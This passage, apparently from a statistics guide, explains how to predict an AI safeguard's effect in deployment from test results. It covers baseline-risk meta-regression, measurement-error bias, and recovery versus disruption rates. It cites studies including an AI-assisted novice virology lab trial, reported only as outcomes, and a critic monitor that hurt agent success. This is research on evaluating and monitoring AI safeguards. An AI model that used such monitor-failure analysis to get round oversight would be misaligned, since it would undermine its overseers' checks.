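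Some of the variation arose because most of the questions were multiple-choice and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split them up. Gringras also tested a version that gave every copy of the model the options, using 200 questions about misconceptions and bias. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama. A deployment where users ask open questions has no options to lose, so it isn't exchangeable with these tests, and knowing this is more useful than having a wide prediction interval.

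### A prediction for an untested laboratory task

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used pooling in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to predict the effect of AI on a task they had not tested. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with AI access, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

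Such small numbers provide little evidence about the effect of AI. The success ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers therefore fitted several Bayesian models to all five tasks after the trial and used cross-validation to choose one. The chosen model partially pooled results across tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. For the core sequence, it estimated a success ratio of 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it.

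The model predicted a success ratio of 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) for a new task of the same general kind. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI assistance in mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest benefit and that an increase of more than 2.6 times was unlikely for a typical task.

The new-task interval is only slightly wider than the one for the core sequence, although a forecast for an untested task should also include variation between tasks. Five tasks, several with low success rates, provide little information about that variation, so the upper limit probably depends partly on the prior. The tasks were also not entirely separate, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production.

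The participants' conversations with the models also give a reason to doubt that all laboratory tasks are exchangeable. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The effect on another task may therefore depend on whether that task requires sequence analysis. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors, and they caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

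## The view that a safeguard's benefit must be modelled on baseline risk

If a safeguard's effect depends on baseline risk, its average effect in tests where failures are common poorly predicts its effect in a deployment where they are rare. People who hold this view therefore test the safeguard in settings with different baseline risks, fit a line relating its effect to baseline risk, and use the line to estimate the effect at the deployment's baseline risk. This method is called *baseline-risk meta-regression*. Medical statisticians also call it control risk regression, because in a drug trial the baseline risk comes from the control group, the patients who do not get the drug.

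The approach is appealing when it is unclear whether the risk ratio or the odds ratio is more likely to stay constant across settings, because the data can show that neither does. But it needs results from many settings, and the simplest way to fit the line relating benefit to baseline risk gives a false slope.

### The L'Abbé plot

According to *Effect Model Law*, an article on predicting which patients benefit from a treatment, L'Abbé, Detsky and O'Rourke recommended in 1987 that meta-analyses include a plot with one point per trial. The horizontal axis is the risk in the control group, and the vertical axis is the risk in the treated group. For a safeguard, these are the failure rates without it and with it. Points on the diagonal mean no effect, points below it mean fewer failures with the safeguard, and points above it mean more.

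The running example, in which failures fall from 40% to 10%, is a single point on this plot. Each measure of effect, if constant, gives a different line through that point:

- A constant risk difference of −30 points is a line parallel to the diagonal. It reaches zero failures at a baseline risk of 30%.
- A constant risk ratio of 0.25 is a straight line from the bottom left corner, where nothing fails.
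- A constant success ratio of 1.5 is a straight line to the top right corner, where everything fails. It reaches zero failures at a baseline risk of 33%.
- A constant odds ratio of one sixth is a curve that joins the two corners and sags below the diagonal.

With several settings, you can see which line the points follow. The plot is less helpful for rare failures, because settings with baseline risks of 1% and 0.1% lie almost on top of each other. Using log-odds on both axes spreads them out and turns the odds-ratio curve into a straight line parallel to the diagonal.

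The points may follow none of these lines. *Effect Model Law* reports that Lubsen and Tijssen used this kind of plot in 1989 to suggest that a treatment that helps on average may harm patients at low risk, though they did not base this on real data. The curve for such a treatment would start above the diagonal and cross below it as baseline risk rises. A regression could detect this crossing, but assuming a constant ratio below 1 rules it out.

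### Why the simplest regression gives a false slope

Suppose a safeguard lowers failures from 10% to 5% in a typical setting, an odds ratio of 0.47, and has the same odds ratio in every other setting. An analyst calculates the log odds ratio in each setting and regresses it on the observed baseline log-odds. The slope should be zero, but it will usually be negative.

Each test contains a limited number of cases, so chance can produce too many or too few failures without the safeguard. Too many failures make both the baseline risk and the safeguard's benefit look larger than they are, while too few make both look smaller. Because the same error affects both quantities, they appear to be related, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

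To calculate the false slope, let $\xi_i$ be the true baseline log-odds in setting $i$ and $\delta$ the constant log odds ratio. The observed log-odds without and with the safeguard are

$$\hat\xi_i = \xi_i + e_i, \qquad \hat\eta_i = \xi_i + \delta + u_i,$$

where $e_i$ and $u_i$ are independent sampling errors. The measured effect is the difference between them:

$$\hat\eta_i - \hat\xi_i = \delta + u_i - e_i.$$

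The error $e_i$ appears in the effect with a minus sign and in the observed baseline with a plus sign. If it has variance $s^2$, the covariance between the two is $-s^2$. The observed baselines have variance $\sigma^2 + s^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true baseline log-odds between settings. A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, so

$$\text{false slope} = \frac{-s^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

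As with the log odds ratio, $s^2$ is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the counts, which here are the numbers of failures and successes without the safeguard. The table gives the false slope when true baseline log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Cases without safeguard, per setting | Typical baseline risk | Expected failures | $s^2$ | False slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.111 | −0.31 |
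| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.011 | −0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.101 | −0.29 |

The bias depends mostly on the number of failures, so a test with a thousand cases can be as biased as one with a hundred if failures are rarer in the larger test.

A slope of −0.31 makes a large difference over a wide range of baseline risks. If the fitted line gives the correct odds ratio of 0.47 at a baseline risk of 10%, it gives 0.27 at 40% and 0.99 at 1%. A developer would conclude that the safeguard is useless where failures are rare, although it would cut them from 1% to 0.48%.

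Adding more settings doesn't remove the bias caused by measurement error. Guolo (2021), in *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, simulated meta-analyses of 10, 20 and 50 trials. When the regression wasn't corrected for this error, fewer than 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope. Adding trials didn't improve this, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

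Regressing the log-odds with the safeguard on the log-odds without it keeps the same error from appearing on both sides of the equation, but it doesn't remove the bias. The correct slope is now 1, and noise in the baseline lowers it to $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$. In the first row of the table this is 0.69, which is too low by 0.31, exactly as before. Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned in the *BMJ* in 1996 that L'Abbé plots are still subject to bias in most circumstances.

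Another possible remedy is to plot the effect against the average of the two groups' log-odds, which treats the groups alike. Senn (1996), in *Relation between treatment benefit and underlying risk in meta-analysis*, a letter replying to Sharp and colleagues, defended "label invariance", the principle that conclusions should not depend on which group carries which label. In the example, however, this method gives a false slope of +0.15, because the two groups' errors do not cancel. The safeguard leaves only five failures in 100 cases, so the log-odds with it are noisier than the log-odds without it.

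Researchers still use the simple regression. Biswas, Srivastava and Hamadttu (2026) used it in *Coronary collateral circulation and mortality in ST-elevation myocardial infarction undergoing primary PCI*, which compared heart-attack patients with and without well-developed natural bypass vessels. Across 17 studies, they regressed the effect on the observed death rate in the comparison group and found a slope of −0.04 (p = 0.038). They concluded that newer studies probably found a weaker association because fewer patients now die.

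In their methods section, Biswas and colleagues describe no correction for noise in the death rates. The review includes studies with fewer than 100 patients, and only about 6% of the comparison patients died, so noise may have produced part of the slope. They also describe the result as consistent with the expectation that the same relative reduction gives a larger absolute benefit at higher risk. That expectation is correct, but it is no reason for the odds ratio to change.

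### A model that allows for noise in the baseline

The solution is to treat the true baseline risk in each setting as unknown. Let $X_i$ be the number of failures among $n_{i0}$ cases without the safeguard, and $Y_i$ the number among $n_{i1}$ cases with it. The full model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
X_i &\sim \text{Binomial}(n_{i0},\, p_{i0}), & \text{logit}(p_{i0}) &= \xi_i,\\
Y_i &\sim \text{Binomial}(n_{i1},\, p_{i1}), & \text{logit}(p_{i1}) &= \alpha + \beta\xi_i + \varepsilon_i,\\
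\xi_i &\sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma^2), & \varepsilon_i &\sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2).
\end{aligned}
$$

This model extends the binomial mixed model described earlier. The line $\alpha + \beta\xi$ relates the true log-odds with and without the safeguard, and $\varepsilon_i$ allows settings with the same baseline risk to differ in how much the safeguard helps.

The odds ratio at a true baseline of $\xi$ is $e^{\alpha + (\beta-1)\xi}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds ratio is the same everywhere, and the model reduces to ordinary pooling. If $\beta$ is 0, the failure rate with the safeguard is the same whatever the baseline risk. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the odds ratio is lower where failures are more common, meaning the safeguard works better there by that measure.

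A normal approximation shows how the model removes the false slope. The observed baseline log-odds have variance $\sigma^2 + s^2$, and their covariance with the observed log-odds under the safeguard is $\beta\sigma^2$. Simple regression divides the covariance by the whole variance. The corrected model in effect subtracts the noise first:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\xi, \hat\eta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\xi) - s^2}.$$

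In the example with 100 cases per setting, the covariance is 0.25 and the variance is 0.361. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.69, but first subtracting the sampling variance of 0.111 from the variance gives the correct value of 1.

Suppose a developer fits the model and finds $\alpha = -1.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$. At a baseline risk of 40%, the log-odds are −0.405, so the log-odds with the safeguard are −1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.405), or −1.92, which is a failure rate of 12.7%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

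| Baseline risk | Failure rate with safeguard | Odds ratio | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.7% | 0.22 | 68% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.31 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.51 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.080% | 0.80 | 20% |

A developer who had tested only at a baseline of 40% and assumed a constant odds ratio would expect 221 failures per 100,000 cases at a baseline of 1%, while the fitted line predicts 509. The gap is this large, even though $\beta$ is fairly close to 1, because 40% and 1% are more than four logits apart.

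The line also predicts that the safeguard stops helping at a log-odds of −8, a baseline risk of about 34 failures per 100,000 cases. Below that risk, it would cause more failures than it prevents. A developer should not rely on this threshold unless some of the tests had baseline risks close to it.

Disher, Cameron and Hutton (2025), in *Bayesian non-parametric lumping and splitting of nodes in Network Meta-Analysis under heterogeneity*, reanalysed 12 trials of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, where the outcome was a substantial improvement in symptoms. The log odds ratio fell by 0.99 for every one-logit increase in baseline risk, with a credible interval from 0.77 to 1.09. In the notation above, $\beta$ is about 0.01, so the share of patients who improved with a drug hardly depended on how many improved without it. Adjusting for baseline risk reduced the standard deviation between trials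 from 0.72 to 0.19. A forecast for a new trial would therefore be much more precise, although the intervals for both standard deviations were wide.

### Tests that use the same cases twice

The usual correction assumes that the errors in the failure rates measured with and without the safeguard are independent. *Improving likelihood-based inference in control rate regression* (Guolo, 2018) sets their covariance to zero because drug trials measure the two rates on separate groups of patients. AI developers often run the same prompts with a safeguard off and then on, so a sample with unusually hard prompts will make both measured rates too high.

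If the errors have covariance $c$, the false slope in the simple regression becomes

$$\frac{c - s^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

A positive covariance makes the bias smaller. One can estimate it from the number of prompts that fail both times. If $B$ of $n$ prompts fail both times, $X$ fail without the safeguard and $Y$ fail with it, the covariance is approximately

$$c = \frac{n(nB - XY)}{X(n-X)\,Y(n-Y)}.$$

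In the example, 10 of 100 prompts fail without the safeguard and 5 fail with it. The table shows what happens if the true odds ratio is constant, so the correct value of $\beta$ is 1.

| Overlap between failures | Covariance | False slope in simple regression | $\beta$ if the corrected model assumes independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of prompts | 0 | −0.31 | 1.00 |
| 3 of the 5 also failed without safeguard | 0.058 | −0.15 | 1.23 |
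| All 5 also failed without safeguard | 0.105 | −0.02 | 1.42 |

When all five failures also occurred without the safeguard, the simple regression is nearly right, and the medical correction makes the estimate worse because it adjusts for a bias that the shared prompts have already removed. A developer who used the slope of 1.42 would forecast a failure rate of 0.17% at a baseline of 1%, when the true rate is 0.48%.

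Language models often reply differently to the same prompt, so the overlap will usually be incomplete and neither method will be right. Analysts can solve this by including the covariance in the model or by modelling the four possible outcomes of each pair of runs. Guolo writes the general model to allow for such a covariance and warns that errors from the same study may not be independent.

### Adding further predictors

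Medical statisticians worked out the corrected model over several years. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis*, describe McIntosh's *The Population Risk as an Explanatory Variable in Research Synthesis of Clinical Trials* (1996) as among the first papers to show how errors in baseline risk distort results. Also in 1996, Sharp and colleagues called for better statistical methods or, preferably, analyses based on patients' measured characteristics. *Variation in baseline risk as an explanation of heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (1997) regressed log-odds in the treated group on log-odds in the control group and corrected the slope for sampling error. *Investigating underlying risk as a source of heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (1997), by Thompson, Smith and Sharp, addressed the same problem.

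Arends and colleagues reanalysed three medical meta-analyses in *Baseline Risk as Predictor of Treatment Benefit* (2000). Tran and Guolo cite the paper for both the normal approximation to the sampling errors and binomial counts. Guolo also credits it with letting baseline risks follow a mixture of normal distributions.

Tran and Guolo add another characteristic of each setting, $\zeta_i$, to the line:

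$$\eta_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\xi_i + \beta_2\zeta_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the true log-odds with treatment, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ used above. The new characteristic might be the country where a trial took place, which is known exactly, or the average age of its patients. An average from a small sample is uncertain, and its error may be correlated with the errors in the failure rates because both are measured on the same patients. For AI tests, $\zeta_i$ might be the share of requests in a foreign language or the average length of a conversation.

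Calculating these correlations requires details that published trials often omit, such as the average age of patients who died and of those who survived. Tran and Guolo therefore also propose a simpler version that assumes the unknown correlations are zero and adjusts the standard errors to allow for the error in that assumption.

They tested both versions on simulated data, with 10 or 20 trials of 15 to 200 patients per group. The true $\beta_1$ was 1. These are the results for 20 trials with a remaining variance between trials, $\tau^2$, of 0.1.

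| Added characteristic | Bias in $\beta_1$, uncorrected | Bias in $\beta_1$, corrected | Bias in $\tau^2$, uncorrected | Bias in $\tau^2$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | −0.061 | +0.012 | +0.120 | −0.036 |
| Share of patients with a trait | −0.064 | +0.009 | +0.147 | −0.030 |
| Average of a measurement | −0.084 | +0.006 | +0.147 | −0.033 |

The correction removes nearly all the bias in the slope. Without it, the bias is modest because baseline log-odds in the simulations had a standard deviation of 1, so true differences were large compared with the noise. The false-slope formula predicts a bias of about −0.07 under these conditions, close to what Tran and Guolo found.

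The bias in $\tau^2$ is more serious. The uncorrected analysis more than doubled the apparent variation between trials, which would make a forecast for a new setting look less certain than it is. The corrected analysis underestimated the variation by about a third. The version that ignored the unknown correlations did about as well as the full one, and the calculations failed in fewer than 3% of the simulated datasets.

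With only 10 trials, chance would usually cause a larger error in a single analysis than the bias that correcting the slope is meant to remove. The uncorrected estimates were off by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, but the corrected estimates varied across simulated datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

Tran and Guolo then applied the model to ten studies of COVID-19 deaths among people with and without schizophrenia. These studies compare risk groups rather than treatments, but the mathematics is the same. The death rate among people without schizophrenia ranged from 0.5% to 49%. With baseline risk as the only predictor, the corrected slope was 0.76 with a standard error of 0.09. By this estimate, schizophrenia multiplied the odds of death by about 3.5 where 1% of people without schizophrenia died, but by only 1.3 where 40% did.

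When Tran and Guolo added average age to the model, the slope rose to 1.07 with a standard error of 0.19, and the apparent effect of baseline risk on the odds ratio disappeared. Older populations have higher death rates, so the effect in the first model may have come from age. Ten studies are too few to be sure, especially since one included only four people with schizophrenia.

### Too few settings

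Few AI safeguards are likely to be tested in as many as ten settings, and standard methods are unreliable even with that many. Guolo's 2018 paper simulated meta-analyses of 5, 10 and 20 trials and found that ordinary confidence intervals contained the true slope much less often than they should, because the theory behind them is accurate only for large samples. Guolo recommends a correction called Skovgaard's statistic, which brought coverage close to 95% even with five trials. The correction makes the stated uncertainty more accurate, but it doesn't make the estimate of the slope more precise.

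In Guolo's later simulations, the software found no usable answer in about 15% of attempts to fit the corrected model when there were ten trials and little variation between them.

Gringras's results for six AI models with the map-reduce scaffold show how little a handful of settings can establish. Fitting the same line to the failure rates without and with the scaffold gives a slope of 1.00, the value expected under a constant odds ratio, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 1.95. The scaffold's effect varied too much between models for six of them to show whether it depended on baseline risk.

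### The assumed distribution of baseline risks

The corrected model assumes that the true baseline log-odds follow a normal distribution. A collection of AI tests may instead form two clusters, one of hostile tests where half the cases fail and one of ordinary tests where almost none do.

The assumption matters less for the slope than for the remaining variation, $\tau^2$. Guolo simulated baseline risks with two clusters and with a skewed distribution, and the corrected slopes were still almost unbiased. But the estimates of $\tau^2$ were too low, which made the confidence intervals too narrow when there were few trials. Tran and Guolo used a more strongly skewed distribution and found more bias in the corrected slopes, though still much less than in the uncorrected ones.

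Some methods avoid the assumption. One, called *simulation-extrapolation* or SIMEX, adds more noise to the data and measures how the slope changes. In the example with 100 cases per setting, the uncorrected slope is 0.69. Doubling the noise variance lowers it to 0.53, and tripling it lowers it to 0.43. The analyst fits a curve through these values and extends it to zero noise to estimate what the slope would be without noise.

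The answer depends on the shape of the curve. Guolo used a quadratic, which would give a slope of about 0.92 here instead of the correct 1. That would remove roughly three quarters of the bias. In the simulations, SIMEX always gave an answer, and its confidence intervals were often more accurate than those of other methods when there were few trials, but its estimates varied more.

### Extrapolating below the tested range

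An analyst applies a fitted regression to a new setting by inserting that setting's value of the predictor. *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects for Use in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Welton, Soares and colleagues, 2015) describes this step for health-policy decisions. The step is safe only if the new value lies within the range that the studies covered. Tests with baseline risks between 20% and 60% span 1.8 logits, and a deployment with a baseline risk of 0.1% lies 5.5 logits below the lowest.

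A small error in the slope has a larger effect on predictions further from the tested baseline risks. If the tests centre on a baseline risk of 30%, an error of 0.1 in $\beta$ changes the predicted odds of failure at a baseline risk of 0.1% by a factor of 1.8.

The true relationship may also not be a straight line in log-odds. Suppose a safeguard removes three quarters of failures at every baseline risk. Between baseline risks of 20% and 60%, a line in log-odds with a slope of 0.68 fits this safeguard almost perfectly. At 40%, it predicts a failure rate of 9.3% when the true rate is 10%, and few tests could detect the difference. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, the same line predicts 126 failures per 100,000 cases with the safeguard, compared with 100 without it. The developer would conclude that the safeguard does harm and might switch it off, even though it would reduce failures to 25 per 100,000.

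A single large test at a low baseline risk would reveal this mistake, but more hostile tests would not, because both shapes fit them. To measure a failure rate near 25 per 100,000 with reasonable precision, the low-risk test would need several hundred thousand cases, or some way of finding the failures without checking every reply.

### Confounding between settings

Even a well-measured slope within the tested range may not be due to baseline risk. Testers do not assign baseline risks at random, so settings with many failures also differ from settings with few in other ways. For AI safeguards, the tests with the highest baseline risks may use the most skilled attackers or the oldest models. A filter might then work better in those tests because it recognises old attacks, not because baseline risk is high.

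*Colchicine and Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2026), a meta-analysis of eight trials of an anti-inflammatory drug in patients with diseased arteries, shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. The log risk ratio fell by 0.077 for each percentage point of risk in the control group (p = 0.002). Taken literally, this slope would mean that a group with 10 percentage points more risk had a risk ratio less than half as high.

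But the drug also looked less effective in later trials and in larger ones. Adding publication year to the model reduced the variance between trials from 0.043 to 0.009, and adding trial size reduced it to 0.006. Later trials were larger, and both year and size were correlated with the kind of patients and how the outcome was defined. According to the paper, eight trials cannot separate these explanations, and its slopes describe the trials without showing what caused the variation.

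Glasziou and Sanders (2002) argue that real causes of variation are best studied within studies rather than between them. When only study-level results are available, they recommend adjusting for features of study design that could create a false pattern. AI developers have an advantage because they can change baseline risk on purpose. They could run the same attacks on a weaker and a stronger model, or rewrite the same requests to be easier or harder, keeping everything else the same. If the safeguard's odds ratio changed in the same way in both experiments, baseline risk would be a more convincing explanation.

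### Relations that hold between settings but not within them

Baseline risk usually varies within a deployment too. Welton and colleagues recommend averaging a forecast over the distribution of the predictor in the target setting. In an earlier example, 2% of cases had a baseline risk of 40% and the rest had one of 0.2%, for an overall risk of about 1%. Applying the line with $\alpha = -1.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$ to each group and averaging the results by group size gives a failure rate of 0.39% with the safeguard. Applying it to the overall 1% instead gives 0.51%.

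The first forecast is better only if the line describes differences between cases within a setting. The developer fitted the line to differences between settings, and the trend between settings can be the opposite of the trend within them, as in this hypothetical example.

| Setting and requests | Cases | Failures without safeguard | Failures with safeguard | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
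| Hostile test, easier requests | 500 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Hostile test, harder requests | 500 | 300 | 90 | 70% |
| Hostile test, total | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 75% |
| Ordinary use, easier requests | 9,000 | 180 | 72 | 60% |
| Ordinary use, harder requests | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 20% |
| Ordinary use, total | 10,000 | 380 | 232 | 39% |

The safeguard prevents a larger share of failures in the hostile test, where baseline risk is 40%, than in ordinary use, where it is 3.8%. Within each setting, however, it prevents a smaller share of failures on riskier requests. This could happen if the safeguard detects the crude attacks that are common in the test but is less effective against difficult requests of any kind.

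Epidemiologists call the mistake of applying the first pattern to the second *ecological bias*. Here a developer who made it would expect the safeguard to work best on the riskiest requests in ordinary use, where it prevents only a fifth of failures. Welton and colleagues say that avoiding this bias ideally requires data on individual patients, although subgroup results are enough when the outcome either happens or doesn't. Companies that test AI systems normally have a record of every case, so they can check the pattern within each setting before relying on a line fitted across settings.

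## The view that failures prevented and failures caused must be counted separately

A regression on baseline risk uses only the net change in failures, so a safeguard that prevents 40 failures and causes 10 looks the same as one that prevents 30 and causes none. The two would perform differently in a setting with fewer failures, because there would be fewer failures to prevent and more successes to turn into failures.

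People who hold this view do not expect the risk ratio, the odds ratio or any other summary of benefit to carry over by nature. They measure separately the share of failing cases that the safeguard rescues (the recovery rate, $r$) and the share of successful cases that it spoils (the disruption rate, $d$). If both rates carry over, the failure rate with the safeguard depends only on the baseline risk $p$:

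$$p_1 = p(1-r) + (1-p)d.$$

Here $p(1-r)$ counts the failures that the safeguard leaves in place, and $(1-p)d$ counts the ones it causes.

### The break-even baseline

A safeguard helps only if it prevents more failures than it causes, so $pr$ must be larger than $(1-p)d$. The two are equal at a baseline risk of

$$p^* = \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Below this break-even baseline, the safeguard does more harm than good.

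Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p_1 = d + (1-r-d)p$, which is a straight line if $r$ and $d$ are fixed. On a L'Abbé plot, the line runs from a height of $d$, where no case would fail without the safeguard, to $1-r$, where every case would. It crosses the diagonal at $p^*$. A regression in log-odds gives a different curve, and the two can differ greatly where failures are rare.

The formula also shows when a ratio stays constant:

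$$\text{risk ratio} = (1-r) + d\,\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad \text{success ratio} = (1-d) + r\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the safeguard never causes a failure, $d$ is zero and the risk ratio is $1-r$ at every baseline. If it never prevents one, $r$ is zero and the success ratio is always $1-d$. When both rates are above zero, both ratios vary with the baseline, and the risk ratio grows without limit as failures become rarer.

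Many combinations of $r$ and $d$ fit the running example, in which failures fall from 40% to 10%. The table gives the failure rate with the safeguard for three of them.

| Baseline risk | r = 75%, d = 0 | r = 75.75%, d = 0.5% | r = 82.5%, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 19.5% | 15% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.74% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.52% | 5.0% |

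The safeguard in the middle column turns one success in 200 into a failure, which has little effect on the results of a hostile test. When the baseline failure rate is 1%, it leaves three times as many failures as a constant risk ratio would predict. When the baseline is 0.1%, it makes failures five times as common as they would be without it.

A hostile test provides plenty of failing cases for measuring the recovery rate $r$, but when failures are rare in deployment, a safeguard's net effect depends mostly on the disruption rate $d$. At a baseline failure rate of 0.1%, a safeguard with a 75% recovery rate helps only if it disrupts fewer than 0.075% of successes. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test the safeguard on about 4,000 cases that succeed without it and find no disruptions.

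A company whose safeguard is always on observes $p_1$ but not $p$. It could invert the formula to estimate $p$ as $(p_1-d)/(1-r-d)$. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with $1-r$ in place of the detection rate and $d$ in place of the false-positive rate, and it is just as sensitive to errors in those rates. With the middle column's rates, a live failure rate of 0.74% implies a baseline risk of 1%. If $d$ were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the same live rate would imply a baseline of about 0.6%.

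### Why the two rates might stay the same

Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, consider a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%, and ask what it would do in a population where 10% of people have the side effect without it. The predicted risk is 15% with a constant risk ratio, 14.4% with a constant odds ratio and 10.9% with a constant success ratio.

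They arrive at 10.9% by considering only the people the drug can harm. If the drug never prevents the side effect, then in the trial it caused the side effect in one of every 98 people who would otherwise have been unaffected, a disruption rate of about 1%. In the new population, 90% of people could still be harmed. A prediction of 15% would mean that the drug harms 5.6% of them, more than five times the share in the trial. They see no reason to expect such an increase just because the other 10% were already going to have the side effect.

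Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, a paper that borrows Mindel Sheps's title, describe a mechanism that would keep the rate constant. Suppose some people have a trait that makes penicillin trigger anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The trait works like a switch, since penicillin causes the reaction in people who have it and does nothing to the others. The success ratio is then one minus the share of people with the trait. It is the same in two populations if three conditions hold:

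- The trait is equally common in both.
- Penicillin never prevents anaphylaxis.
- The trait is unrelated to the other causes of anaphylaxis.

By the same reasoning, the risk ratio is constant for a treatment that only prevents bad outcomes, so the argument leads to Sheps's rule. Huitfeldt and colleagues call the last two conditions strong assumptions that researchers must judge case by case.

*Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) claims that Sheps's choice of ratio is unique because plausible biological mechanisms could make it stable. This is debatable, because Wang and colleagues' argument for a constant odds ratio also rests on a mechanism, in which a drug moves a quantity such as blood pressure by a fixed amount. They disagree about whether a treatment determines the outcome in some cases and has no effect in the rest, or shifts every case by some amount. AI safeguards may include both kinds. A filter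 that blocks every reply naming certain chemicals affects only those replies, and its disruption rate depends on how often harmless replies name them. Safety training that makes a model slightly more cautious about everything seems closer to the second kind.

Colnet and colleagues prove that one can split a treatment's effect on a yes-or-no outcome into these two rates, whatever the mechanism. The claim that the rates carry over is still an assumption. When a treatment has effects in only one direction, Colnet and colleagues choose the same ratio as Sheps.

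Their formulas also show that a setting's overall recovery rate is the average of the recovery rates for each kind of failure, weighted by that kind's share of all failures. Suppose a safeguard fixes 90% of failures from crude attacks and 20% of failures from subtle ones. If crude attacks cause 80% of the failures in a test, the overall recovery rate is 76%. If they cause 20% of the failures in deployment, the overall rate there is 34%, even though the safeguard handles each kind of attack as well as it did in the test.

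### Running the same case both ways

An AI developer can run each task once with the safeguard off and once with it on, then count the recoveries and disruptions. Medical researchers usually can't do this, because each patient in a trial gets only one treatment. They learn only $p$ and $p_1$, which gives them one equation with two unknowns, $r$ and $d$. In the running example, $r$ could be anywhere from 75% to 100%, with $d$ rising alongside it from 0% to 16.7%. At a baseline failure rate of 10%, those combinations predict failure rates from 2.5% to 15%.

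A trial can therefore determine these rates only with an extra assumption, usually that the treatment never causes the outcome or never prevents it. Huitfeldt and colleagues (2016) use the heart drug amiodarone to show that this assumption may hold for one outcome but not another. The drug prevents irregular heartbeats in some patients and causes them in others, but it probably doesn't prevent lung scarring in anyone.

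A wrong assumption can reverse the forecast. In another of their examples, a treatment prevents 95% of bad outcomes but causes them in 1% of people who would otherwise be fine. It roughly doubles the risk where the baseline is 0.5% and cuts it by three quarters where the baseline is 5%. Researchers who studied only the low-risk population and assumed a constant risk ratio would reject the treatment for the higher-risk population, where it is very useful.

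### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to AI agents in *The Intervention Paradox*, a preprint from the AI company Writer. They trained a small critic model to monitor an agent as it worked and predict whether it would fail. They used 7,636 steps from attempts at two benchmarks, HotPotQA and GAIA, as training data. On new tasks from these benchmarks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

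The researchers set the system to step in when the critic put the probability of failure above 60%. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while the other kept the action and added a warning. They tested each version with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for a total of four variants. The tests covered 100 HotPotQA questions that require combining several facts, 30 GAIA tasks for general assistants, and 202 ALFWorld tasks in a simulated household. The table gives the change in success rate for the best and worst variants, calculated from the paper's success rates.

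| Benchmark | Agent's model | Failure rate without critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | −2.3 points | −7.3 points |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 81.1% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 65.6% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 53.3% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
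| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 94.2% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 85.3% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The critic raised success only on ALFWorld, where more than 80% of tasks failed without it, and even there the gains were small. The largest was 2.8 points (p = 0.014), which Vasudev and colleagues treat as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size. They write that no variant did harm on ALFWorld, but their figures include three small drops.

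Most of the damage came from interrupting agents that were already right. In one HotPotQA example, Qwen immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but after three interventions it searched at length and answered 2004. MiniMax often got stuck undoing its own actions until it ran out of steps, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

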